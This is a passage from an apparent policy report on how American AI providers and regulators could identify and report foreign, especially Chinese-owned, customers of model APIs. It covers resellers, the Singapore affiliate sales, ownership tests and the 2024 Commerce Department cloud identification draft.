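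CNAS used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for servers running One-API and New-API, two open-source programs that many resellers use. It found disproportionately many installations in Hong Kong and Singapore compared with similar tools. The scan counted installations, not customers or traffic, and some of the installations may have lawful uses. A server's location also reveals little about where its operator or users are. Qian mentions that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and implies that users in China account for some of it. If she is right, an aggregate report based on network addresses would add these users to Singapore's total and understate China's.

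The House committee goes further and argues that entities answerable to the Chinese state can access every prompt on these services, because the traffic runs over China Telecom and China Unicom. This claim needs more evidence, because a carrier can see where an encrypted request is going but cannot ordinarily read it. The reseller can read it, and Chinese law may compel a reseller within its reach to cooperate, but this would be true whichever carrier it used.

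### What researchers found when they tested resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied the market through its academic customers. They began with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences whose authors had published their code. Of the 92 projects that called language models over an API, 21 used at least one unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched other published code for the resellers' web addresses, repeating the search until no new services appeared. They found 17 services and 187 papers, most of them from institutions in places with restricted access, such as China.

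Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote. The sample includes only sellers that published researchers used, and these seem more likely than most to want a reputation for reliability. If even these are mostly anonymous, regulators would have to identify resellers before they could enforce a law requiring resellers to know their customers.

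Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent on a set of medical questions through Google's own API, but only about 37 percent through each reseller. They found signs that some endpoints supplied a different model from the one advertised, but in the Gemini case they suspected the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning reduced.

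In the newer study, Wu and colleagues compared answers from 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with answers from the official APIs. They found significant differences at seven of the ten cheaper services and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers tested from the United States and chose services with English websites and ordinary payment methods, so their results may not apply to the Chinese-language market.

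These findings suggest that resellers' records could mislead investigators trying to trace distillation. A reseller's records might show a customer buying a billion tokens of Claude when much of that traffic went to a cheaper model or the reseller inflated the count. Investigators would need to compare the reseller's records with the American company's before drawing conclusions about volume. This would be difficult because the American company sees the same traffic spread over many accounts.

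### Requiring intermediaries to identify their customers

Origin reporting could cover these routes if intermediaries had to verify their own customers and either report them or pass their details up the chain. The Atlantic Council's call to disclose the owners at every link of the supply chain implies something similar. The case is fairly strong for cloud companies and large American routers, which are established businesses that already hold account and payment records. A router can also see a customer's requests across all the models it offers, so its report could reveal a pattern that no single developer would notice. CNAS, which proposes that routers join an industry forum, points out that they depend on continued access to American models and so have a reason to cooperate.

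Routers would have reason to object to giving customers' names to developers, who sell to the same businesses and could approach them directly. Reporting the names to a public authority instead would avoid this problem. Alternatively, a router could attach a coded label to each customer's requests. Sun and colleagues propose such labels for a different purpose, to stop one customer from detecting another's stored prompts. The labels could also let a developer tell a router's customers apart without knowing who they are, and an authority could then ask the router to name any customer whose requests looked suspicious.

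The duty would need a careful definition of "intermediary". OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers from reselling accounts or transferring keys, but allow a business to build a product on the API and offer it to its own users. A shop with a chatbot on its website is therefore literally an intermediary, because it forwards its visitors' questions to a model. Requiring the shop to establish its visitors' beneficial owners would be absurd. A rule could exempt products that answer only within a narrow function and cover services that give customers more or less open access to the model. Some coding tools and general assistants would fall between the two, and a distiller would have an incentive to use whichever kind of product the rule exempted.

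Even at an open router like OpenRouter, which reports 10 million users, most users would be irrelevant to distillation. Checking every user and its owners would be expensive and would create a large store of personal data. A triggered report, with fuller checks only above a volume threshold, seems more proportionate.

Some companies would escape the duty by running the routing software themselves. A company that runs a program such as LiteLLM is its own intermediary, so no third party holds a record that could expose it. CNAS concludes that governments cannot regulate this through the software, since anyone can install another copy. But the program does not itself hide its user from the developer, so a company that runs it with a genuine account appears in the developer's records like any direct customer.

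### Sellers and users outside American reach

An American statute could bind AWS and OpenRouter, but an anonymous reseller in Hong Kong would have little reason to obey it. The reseller's business is to hide its customers from the companies that would receive the report. CloseAI lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. Microsoft's December 2024 lawsuit against a group that resold stolen access to its Azure cloud shows the difficulty, since the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

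The United States could pressure foreign intermediaries through the American companies that supply them. It might require those companies to deal only with resellers that check their customers, as the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have done for foreign resellers of cloud services. CNAS also proposes adding foreign routers to the Entity List if they lack adequate customer checks and investigators have identified them as conduits for distillation. This might persuade a router that operates openly and wants to keep its supply to check its customers. But CNAS wrote in June 2026 that BIS did not count API access among the items its export rules control, so a listing might not stop American companies from serving the router. A separate order under emergency economic powers could prohibit the service, but it would bind only US persons and people on US territory. Neither measure would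 help with a reseller that the American company mistakes for an ordinary customer.

Many of the reseller's customers are ordinary people. Qian lists students, professors, independent developers and hobbyists who want a better model or a lower price. Zhang and colleagues chose not to treat use of these services as misconduct in itself, because official access is costly and unavailable in some countries. Still, these customers' traffic makes distillers harder to detect. A report that named every such customer would expose thousands of people to find a few laboratories.

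A rule that encouraged users to give resellers their passports and addresses could also put those users at risk. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 paid and free routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Nine inserted malicious code, and 17 accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted. These were small minorities, but the rule would give such operators more valuable data to steal. Stricter checks by developers also carry risks. Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents and a live photograph in April 2026, and Qian describes a trade in the identities of real people, many from poorer countries, who pass such checks on someone else's behalf. A customer-level report could then name one of them as the owner of an account they had never used.

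DeepLearning.AI's article argues that restrictions can fail to stop determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers. It suggests that businesses wanting to offer American models in China should reach agreements with the companies that make them. Authorised sellers could verify their customers and draw ordinary users away from the grey market, which would leave less traffic for distillers to hide in. But Anthropic's restrictions currently rule out such sales of Claude, and authorised sales would give Chinese firms some of the access those restrictions aim to deny.

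A laboratory might also obtain the data without buying API access. Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that resellers keep their users' prompts and Claude's answers and sell them as training data, but she could not verify how common this is or who buys the data. If it happens, students and programmers would generate the data through their everyday work, and the laboratory that trained on it would not appear in the API customer records of any company in the chain.

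## Sales to Singapore affiliates of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The US Defense Department lists all three parent companies as Chinese military companies, but the sales were reportedly legal. The subsidiaries didn't need a reseller or a false account because OpenAI and Google accepted Singapore companies with Chinese owners. The dispute was about whether the sellers should have taken that ownership into account.

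### What the sellers confirmed

OpenAI and Google both confirmed the sales, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. OpenAI told the newspaper that nobody may use its models directly from mainland China, but that it serves certain Chinese-owned firms in countries where it can apply protections and monitor for abuse. It said "nationality alone" should not determine who gets access. Google said its tools are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation, but conceded that a determined user can get around a geographic restriction.

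Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* describes OpenAI and Google as giving access through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong. This seems too broad for OpenAI, whose list of supported countries and territories for its API in June 2026 included Singapore but not Hong Kong.

There is good public evidence that the sales took place, since the sellers had no reason to admit to them falsely, but their extent is unknown. Neither news account specifies which models the subsidiaries used, how much they bought or what they did with it. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not respond.

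In June, the month before the report, OpenAI had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and had reported the activity to the US government. This was in effect a voluntary triggered report. The trigger was the users' behaviour, since OpenAI did not object to Chinese ownership in itself. It is unclear whether the suspended users worked for the Singapore subsidiary, how OpenAI connected them to Alibaba, or what information it gave the government. The connection would have been obvious if they had signed up under the subsidiary's name. Otherwise, OpenAI would have needed evidence like the request metadata that Anthropic used to identify DeepSeek's researchers.

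A Singapore address is weak evidence of evasion. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) describes how the city has attracted AI companies from the United States and China. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened applied AI laboratories there, Anthropic has been recruiting, and Tencent has increased its investment.

### What the Section 1260H list prohibits

The list takes its name from Section 1260H of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which requires the Defense Department to identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The main legal consequence of being listed comes from a later act, which since 30 June 2026 has barred the department from signing contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From June 2027, the act will also bar the department from buying listed companies' goods and services through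 other suppliers.

The 1260H rules limit what the Pentagon buys. They do not stop OpenAI from selling to Tencent, freeze Tencent's assets or require an American exporter to get a licence. The Commerce Department's Entity List imposes licence requirements on exports, and the Treasury's list of sanctioned parties blocks their property and forbids most dealings with them. A company on the 1260H list is not automatically on either of the other two.

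OpenAI's own location restrictions prevented Chinese parent companies from signing contracts for its API, and federal rules blocked direct access to a few models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The Next Web writes that a Chinese firm "blacklisted in Washington" can set up a Singapore unit to sign contracts that its parent cannot. This could mislead readers, because the 1260H list did not prevent the parent from signing. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*, US rules restricted access from China but did not broadly cover the overseas subsidiaries of listed firms.

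Congress could still use the list to decide which customers a provider must report. A provider would check its customers' owners against the published list, which is easier than judging whether a customer is suspicious. But the list is meant to identify links to China's military, and it can change when a customer's ownership has not. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling its designation "arbitrary and capricious", one of the grounds on which American courts overturn agency decisions. If Alibaba won, a duty based on the list would no longer apply to its Singapore subsidiary, even if the subsidiary still used a model in the same way.

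Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants tighter export controls instead. He argues that Chinese companies should not have access to the most advanced American models, regardless of where they log in. Providers would have the same difficulty proving Chinese ownership as under a reporting duty, but a customer wrongly identified as Chinese-owned would lose access.

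### How the providers restrict location

OpenAI's country restrictions depend mainly on where people connect from and how they pay. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that using its services from an unsupported country may lead to a block or suspension, and that using a payment method from one will lead to a block. Someone who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in while travelling, and the error can continue after they return home until they clear their browser's stored data.

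OpenAI also prohibits customers from "offering access" outside the supported countries, so Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could break the rules by letting colleagues in Hangzhou use its account, but not just by belonging to a company based there.

Anthropic likewise limits its API to listed locations (*Where is the Claude API supported?*, 2026). A January 2026 version of its commercial terms requires customers and their users to comply with its policy on supported regions, which also covers ownership.

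### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains a change that prohibits use by organisations controlled, through their ownership, from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. Since Anthropic introduced this threshold with the word "includes", it can presumably also refuse a customer that a Chinese company controls with a smaller share.

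Anthropic's main argument was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that moving a subsidiary abroad doesn't remove this pressure. It added that subsidiaries might use Claude to build military applications or to advance their own AI through distillation, and also mentioned competition with American and allied technology companies. OpenAI's policy relies more on monitoring customers. The two companies therefore disagree about whether monitoring can make up for the risk posed by a customer's owner.

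An Anthropic executive expected the rule to reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* reported. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, called the rule the first formal public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. In July 2026, Anthropic still described itself as the only frontier developer to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad, and the replies from OpenAI and Google are consistent with that.

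The rule has been difficult to enforce. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises another Financial Times investigation, which found that the Chinese payments company Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. It also found that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and that other firms had used foreign subsidiaries' accounts on cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not US or Chinese law.

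Ant's accounts are the most relevant to origin reporting because, if the report is right, a company based in China obtained business accounts through a Singapore entity, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. ByteDance's engineers would be harder to find by checking companies, because their subscriptions were personal and only ByteDance's own expense records linked them to the company.

Anthropic has responded by looking for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer. This is less useful for Singapore than for most places because Singapore and China keep the same time. The name of the zone might still distinguish a computer set to Shanghai time from one set to Singapore time, but a user can change that setting in a few seconds.

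Anthropic also told Congress in June 2026 that it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fraudulent accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude. That is more than the 16 million exchanges Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together in February. Alibaba had not commented on the allegation when Il Sole 24 Ore reported it.

Alibaba thus appears to have been an acknowledged customer of OpenAI while allegedly using false accounts at Anthropic, which had banned it. Bans may lead Chinese companies to hide their identities, and open sales may leave better records, since a subsidiary that can buy under its own name has less reason to use a false one. But a distiller also has reason to use false accounts at a provider that accepts its business, because they keep its queries separate from its main account. OpenAI suspected Alibaba-linked users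 of distillation too, and its policy of open sales did not prevent the activity that led to their suspension.

### What identity checks ask for

OpenAI began requiring some API customers to verify themselves in 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that, under the first version, an organisation needed a government-issued identity document to use certain future models, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. By October 2026, OpenAI had separated business verification from individual verification and tightened the limit to one account or organisation per individual.

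For a business, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists the legal name, the registered or operating address, contact information and the organisation's activities or intended use. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the person applying is authorised to do so. It may check the answers against government records and screen the organisation for compliance risks. The list does not include shareholders, beneficial owners or a parent company.

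The person who completes OpenAI's identity check must use a document from a country or territory that OpenAI supports. A Chinese passport would not qualify, but a Chinese-owned company in Singapore could ask a Singaporean employee to complete the check. OpenAI requires verification only for certain products, models and programmes, and a customer that fails can keep using whatever it already had. OpenAI may never collect these details from customers who don't need the restricted features.

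Anthropic's requirements are similar. As of August 2026, its *Identity verification on Claude* asks organisations for their legal name, address and business registration number. A representative provides a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries and requires verification in only a few situations, including when it checks accounts for signs of abuse. It, too, does not list owners or a parent company among the information it needs, even though its terms bar some customers because of who owns them.

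Either company may investigate ownership in other ways. Sales staff can ask a large customer about its parent, and screening services can look up a registration number in corporate databases. Many subsidiaries also use their parent's name. But neither company has published a requirement that every business customer disclose its owners. If a law required them to report only the information they already collect at verification, their reports would list Singapore companies and their representatives but have no field for the parent company.

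### Working out who owns a customer

A law that added such a column would have to define ownership, and the usual definitions can give different results for the same company. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, and unrelated investors own the rest. The holding company owns 45 percent of an API customer, and a Singaporean founder owns the other 55 percent. The Chinese company's indirect share of the customer is 60 percent of 45 percent, or 27 percent.

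The Chinese company's 27 percent stake in the customer is above the 25 percent threshold in the Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule for cloud companies closely resembled. But a beneficial owner must be an individual, so the provider has to consider the Chinese company's shareholders instead. If each shareholder's stake in the Chinese company is multiplied by 27 percent, an individual would need to own about 93 percent of that company to reach the threshold. Someone who owned 90 percent would have only 24.3 percent of the customer. Without such an owner, the founder in Singapore would be reported and the customer would look entirely Singaporean.

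An individual with substantial control also counts as a beneficial owner, even without owning any shares. Senior officers have such control, as does anyone who can appoint most of the board. If an agreement let the Chinese company choose the customer's directors, the executives who made that choice might count as beneficial owners. The provider would need to see the agreement to find this out, because a share register would not show it.

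The Treasury's 50 percent rule serves a different purpose, which is to extend sanctions to any entity that sanctioned parties together own at least half of, directly or indirectly. The Singapore affiliates' parents are on the 1260H list, but that alone doesn't currently bring the affiliates under the rule. A reporting law could still borrow the rule's method, which does not multiply percentages along the chain of ownership. If the Chinese company were under sanctions, its 60 percent stake would bring the holding company under them too, and the holding company's entire 45 percent stake in the customer would count. The rule would not cover the customer, because 45 percent is less than half. If the holding company raised its stake to 50 percent, the rule would cover the customer, although the Chinese company's multiplied share would be only 30 percent.

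The customer also falls below Anthropic's threshold of more than 50 percent, whether the Chinese company's share is counted as 27 or 45 percent. The method of calculation would matter if the holding company owned 60 percent of the customer. Multiplying the stakes would then give the Chinese company 36 percent, while the Treasury's approach would count 60 percent. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it calculates indirect ownership. A joint venture owned exactly half by a Chinese company would meet the Treasury's threshold but not Anthropic's.

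A test based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, as in the November 2026 chip rule, depends on what counts as a parent. If a parent must own a majority, the customer has no parent, because its majority owner is the founder rather than a company, and it would be classed as Singaporean. If control is enough, an agreement letting the Chinese company choose the customer's board would make that company the parent, and the customer would be classed as Chinese.

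The results differ again for a wholly owned subsidiary of a large listed company. Suppose a listed Chinese company owns all of a Singapore customer, and no individual owns more than 10 percent of the listed company. No individual then holds 25 percent of the customer, so the provider could truthfully report that the customer has no beneficial owner by shareholding. The provider would still have to report anyone with substantial control, but that might be a manager living in Singapore, whose name and address would reveal nothing about the parent.

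| Test | Customer with a 27 percent indirect Chinese share | Subsidiary wholly owned by a widely held Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Individual with at least 25 percent | Finds a Chinese owner only if one person owns about 93 percent or more of the Chinese company | Finds nobody |
| Individual with substantial control | Depends on who runs the customer or chooses its board | May find only local managers |
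| Treasury's 50 percent rule, if the Chinese company were under sanctions | Not covered, at 45 percent | Covered |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Below the threshold, but covered if Chinese owners have control | Covered |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | China only if control without a majority is enough | China |

The subsidiary in the right-hand column is closer to the affiliates in the Financial Times report, since Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all publicly traded. Published accounts of the case do not give the exact shareholdings in the Singapore companies that bought from OpenAI and Google, but they describe the companies as subsidiaries, which normally implies majority ownership or control. A headquarters test would probably identify them as Chinese with little effort. Under the 25 percent test for individuals, the provider could have to check thousands of shareholders and still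 identify no one.

The word "headquarters" matters because the listed parent companies of all three groups are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run their businesses from Hangzhou, Beijing and Shenzhen. If a form required the parent's country of incorporation, all three subsidiaries could correctly answer "Cayman Islands".

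## The Commerce Department's 2024 proposals on cloud customers and AI developers

The fullest American text on identifying and reporting foreign customers is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule for cloud companies published on 29 January. It never took effect, and its wording would probably have left out ordinary API sales. But it specifies in legal language much that later proposals leave open: which companies must check their customers, what they must ask, and what they must send to the government. In September 2024, BIS separately proposed requiring AI developers to report on their own models and computing clusters.

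The January draft concerned infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. BIS worried about hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. President Trump had ordered the department to write identification rules in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds breach. According to Allison and Triolo, the work stalled early in the Biden administration amid industry objections, then revived with a new focus on AI.

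### Which companies and customers the draft covered

Any US person offering an IaaS product, including an American reseller, would have been a provider. BIS counted a company's foreign branches, which are legally part of it, but not its foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies. If a law on APIs copied this definition, a developer could sign up its Asian customers through a Singapore subsidiary without having to report them, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller.

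For each account, the provider would first have determined whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rule would not have applied. The provider would have had to use reasonable diligence to check a customer's claim to be American, but a customer with a foreign parent could have made that claim truthfully. A company incorporated in Delaware is a US person whoever owns it, and so is anybody located in the United States. Because only individuals counted as beneficial owners, a Delaware subsidiary of a widely held Chinese company, run by managers in California, could have been exempt unless someone abroad exercised substantial control over it.

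Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have collected:

- its name, and any other names it did business under
- its address, and the places from which it would use the service
- the country under whose laws it was organised
- the names of its beneficial owners
- its means and source of payment, such as a card number or virtual currency wallet
- its email address and telephone number
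- the IP addresses it used to access or administer the account, with dates and times

The draft would have recorded geographic origin separately, because it required the place of use as well as the address. The Singapore company with the Beijing parent would have had to state where its engineers worked, not just where it had its office. The provider would also have had to recheck customers' information periodically, which might have caught a later move to Beijing. But the list had no entry for a parent company, so the file might still have named only a local manager.

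BIS left out national identification numbers, which Egan and Heim had wanted for beneficial owners, because public comments persuaded it that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. Providers could verify customers through documents, other methods or both, as long as they could "form a reasonable belief" about each customer's identity. They would also need procedures for refusing, restricting or closing accounts they could not verify, and would have to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used.

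### What the government would have received

Under this part of the draft, providers would have had to check and record this information but not report most of it. BIS wanted it on file so that law enforcement could request it.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archived copy of the proposed regulations, lists what providers would have reported to the department each year. They would have described their verification methods and their customer bases in foreign countries, given their total number of customers, listed their foreign resellers, and stated how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified. This resembles an aggregate report, but the rule would not have required totals by country or by owner. One entry was for the number and locations of "the IaaS provider's foreign beneficial owners", which literally means the people who own the cloud company.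 If BIS meant the people who own its customers, as seems likely from the context, the reports would have come closer to showing foreign ownership, though without linking any owner to a customer.

The draft would have required a provider to report on a named customer within 15 days when a foreign person used, or might use, the provider's servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included most of the customer information listed above and the "ultimate beneficial owner", a term the draft did not define. It would also have included the estimated amount of computation, the start and end dates, the chips used, how the customer protected the model's parameters, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years.

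A provider would have to report once it knew of such training, and "knowledge" included awareness that the training was highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts. In one of BIS's examples, an American company invests in a foreign start-up partly by giving it cloud credits. The company would have to report if it had reason to believe that the start-up would use the credits to train a covered model. BIS left the technical threshold to be set later, so readers of the draft could not tell how many models the rule would cover. Allison and Triolo expected officials to argue that the rule would affect only a handful of foreign companies at first.

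The definition of training covered any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes distillation. Suppose MiniMax had rented American servers to train a large model on Claude's answers. The cloud company would have reported MiniMax and the training run, but the report's listed contents did not include the source of the training data, so Commerce would not have learned that MiniMax was copying Claude. If MiniMax had used its own chips in China, nobody would have reported the training run.

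Allison and Triolo doubted that cloud companies could verify some of the required information. A provider can see that a customer is using a great deal of computing power, but it would have to rely on the customer's word about security breaches. They also thought that foreign governments might resent American companies giving Washington such details about firms in their countries. They suggested instead that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another, while the cloud companies confirmed only that a report had been made. Under a similar arrangement for API customers, Singapore's authorities could report on Singapore companies, whose corporate records they already hold.

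In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported customer identification "despite its limitations" but advised BIS to delay the reports on AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. This distinction is useful for origin reporting because a provider can start checking its own customers before other countries agree on what it should disclose.

### Resellers, exemptions and orders to cut off service

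A cloud company could have sold through a foreign reseller only if the reseller had a written programme for identifying its own customers. The cloud company would have had to give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that the reseller was not following the programme, the cloud company would have had to take steps to close the account, and to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem. The reseller would have sent reports on AI training to the cloud company, which would have forwarded them to Commerce, but the reseller would not have passed on the identities of its other customers.

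A "transfer station" using borrowed accounts would not have submitted a programme, and its American supplier would have had no obligations until the supplier had evidence that an account was being used to resell access.

BIS also proposed letting cloud companies apply for an exemption from the identification rules if they had a programme for detecting and responding to signs of abuse, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. Commerce would have considered whether the company cooperated with law enforcement and joined an industry consortium for sharing threat data. Exempt companies would still have had to file the reports on AI training.

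This exemption makes some sense for distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic used behaviour and shared payment details to help group accounts, and it cited no evidence from ownership records. But a provider that monitored behaviour well might never have asked the Singapore company who owned it, so the exemption would have traded ownership data for better detection.

Commerce could also have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts, either for a particular foreign person or for foreign persons in a country with many malicious users. An order would have lasted up to a year unless renewed, and providers would have had 180 days to comply. A response that took 180 days would have been slow against a distiller like MiniMax, which moved to a new Claude model in a day.

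### Whether access to a model counts as infrastructure

The draft took its definition of an IaaS product from the 2021 order. The product had to provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", and the customer had to be "able to deploy and run software that is not predefined". An ordinary API sale arguably meets the first condition, since the provider's chips process the request. It fails the second because the customer sends text, which is hardly software, to a model that the provider has chosen, installed and controls.

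BIS read its own definition more loosely, writing that it included all services in which customers contract with a third party for access to hardware they do not manage. Taken literally, this would cover almost any online service, including a model API. BIS also listed content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, proxy services, and the service that translates web addresses into IP addresses. Customers don't obviously run their own software on these services either.

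The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition lacked "a Coherent and Rational Scope". Some earlier commenters had asked BIS to exclude companies that sell only finished software or development platforms. An API resembles those products more than it resembles a rented server. The definition is better read to exclude ordinary API sales, because BIS's explanation could not remove a condition from the regulation.

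Under the proposed rule, AWS would have had to identify a foreign account holder who used Claude through Bedrock, because AWS rents out servers, but Anthropic would not have had to identify the same customer buying directly. OpenRouter might have counted as a "proxy service", although BIS probably had in mind services that relay internet traffic. An API feature that let customers upload and run their own code might have brought their accounts under the rule, even though ordinary requests to the model would not have.

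BIS could not have extended the rule to APIs just by adding model providers to the final text, because it had taken the rule's definition from a presidential order and model companies had received no fair notice that the rule might apply to them. The change would probably require an amended order and a new round of public comment.

### What it would have cost

BIS estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure assumes 25 core providers, while the high one assumes 1,837 firms, nearly all of them telecommunications resellers that BIS admitted would mostly be unaffected. Both figures include the cost of setting up identification programmes, checking new accounts, preparing annual updates and certificates, dealing with foreign resellers, and reporting on AI training.

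| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms potentially affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| Share that would need an identification programme | 80 percent | 100 percent |
| New accounts to check, per firm per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Staff cost per check | $39 | $39 |
| Annual cost of checking accounts, all firms | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Annual cost of updating programmes, all firms | $97,440 | $72.8 million |

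The number of accounts is the weakest assumption when applying these figures to APIs, and the cost depends heavily on it. At $39 each, checking the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would have cost about $935,000, more than three times the low estimate for the entire cloud industry. Checking all of OpenRouter's reported 10 million users would cost about $390 million. A sensible rule would cost far less, since many users would be American or too small to matter, and automated checks should cost less than a manager's time. Requiring full checks only above a volume threshold would cost a small fraction of the $390 million.

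In its cost estimate, BIS counted only the time of managers and lawyers. It left out software, payments to identity-checking services, and sales lost when customers gave up or went elsewhere. Its calculation for verifying accounts also covered only new ones, although the draft anticipated that providers would collect information from existing customers too. BIS allowed an average of 20 minutes for a report on AI training, which seems very little for a document covering the customer's owners, payment details and four years of security breaches.

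The government's own costs are unclear. BIS estimated them at $409,200, based on two officials spending ten hours on each of 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour, but those figures multiply to $1,023,000.

No industry group appears to have published a competing total, so the public debate was mostly about whether the rule was workable. Most respondents to an earlier notice in 2021 had told the department to weigh costs against benefits and feared the costs would be substantial. Some thought skilled hackers would evade identity checks, and others thought the threat of being cut off would send customers to foreign cloud companies. The i2Coalition complained that the 2024 draft gave too little guidance on what an adequate programme requires and misjudged who has access to customer information. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce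 Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but found "multiple deficiencies" that it thought would make the proposed solutions ineffective. Commenters also raised conflicts with privacy law.

BIS answered that companies could design programmes to suit their size and risks, that many already collected the required information, and that American resellers could adopt their suppliers' programmes. It refused to exempt small firms as a class, because a hacker could do serious damage through a small provider. It conceded that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits. The case for the rule therefore depended on how much one trusted identity checks to expose people trying to hide.

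### Emergency powers and the fate of the January draft

The draft relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). This law, also the basis of most American sanctions, lets a president regulate dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. President Obama declared the relevant emergency, over malicious cyber activity, in April 2015. President Trump's Executive Order 13984 used it in January 2021 to call for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training and the checks by foreign resellers in October 2023, and the White House told Congress in its *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) that this order responded to the same emergency.

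Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025. This removed the instruction behind the training reports and the most explicit instruction on foreign resellers. It did not affect the 2021 order, which covers identity checks, recordkeeping and cut-offs, and which the draft formally cites as its authority instead of the 2023 order. Commerce could therefore still have tried to finalise the identification rules, but it would have had more trouble justifying the training reports without a new presidential instruction.

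Allison and Triolo reported in April 2024 that officials hoped to finish the rule by the end of that year. They did not, and AGORA's March 2025 copy still marks it as proposed. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, a tracking page from Digital Policy Alert, lists the draft as "processing consultation" and records no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. No final rule or formal withdrawal appears to have followed, so the draft seems to be formally pending but inactive. It imposes no duties on anyone.

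### The September proposal and the choice of authority

The September proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct and study the industries on which national defence depends. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), explains that Biden's 2023 order had told Commerce to use the Act to collect information on AI. BIS would have amended its existing regulations for defence industry surveys to do this.

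Companies that trained models or acquired computing clusters above set thresholds would have had to notify BIS every quarter, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies with nothing to report would sometimes have had to confirm that. *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), a summary by the law firm Skadden, says the reports would have covered, among other things, who owned and held a model's parameters, how the developer protected them, and how the model performed in structured tests for flaws. BIS said it wanted to know whether models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and had a limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries.

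A developer could have answered every question without mentioning a customer. The question about parameters comes closest to distillation, but it concerns theft of the model, and a distiller does not need to steal the model. Trump also removed the presidential instruction behind the September proposal when he revoked the 2023 order, and that proposal too appears never to have become final.

The statutes behind the two proposals suit different kinds of origin report. IEEPA is the better basis for reports on named foreign customers because it covers dealings with foreign parties and expressly allows the president to demand records and reports on them. It could also support an order to stop serving a customer, which a survey power could not. And it can reach property in which a foreign national has an interest, so BIS's definitions, not the statute, kept the Delaware subsidiary outside the January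 draft.

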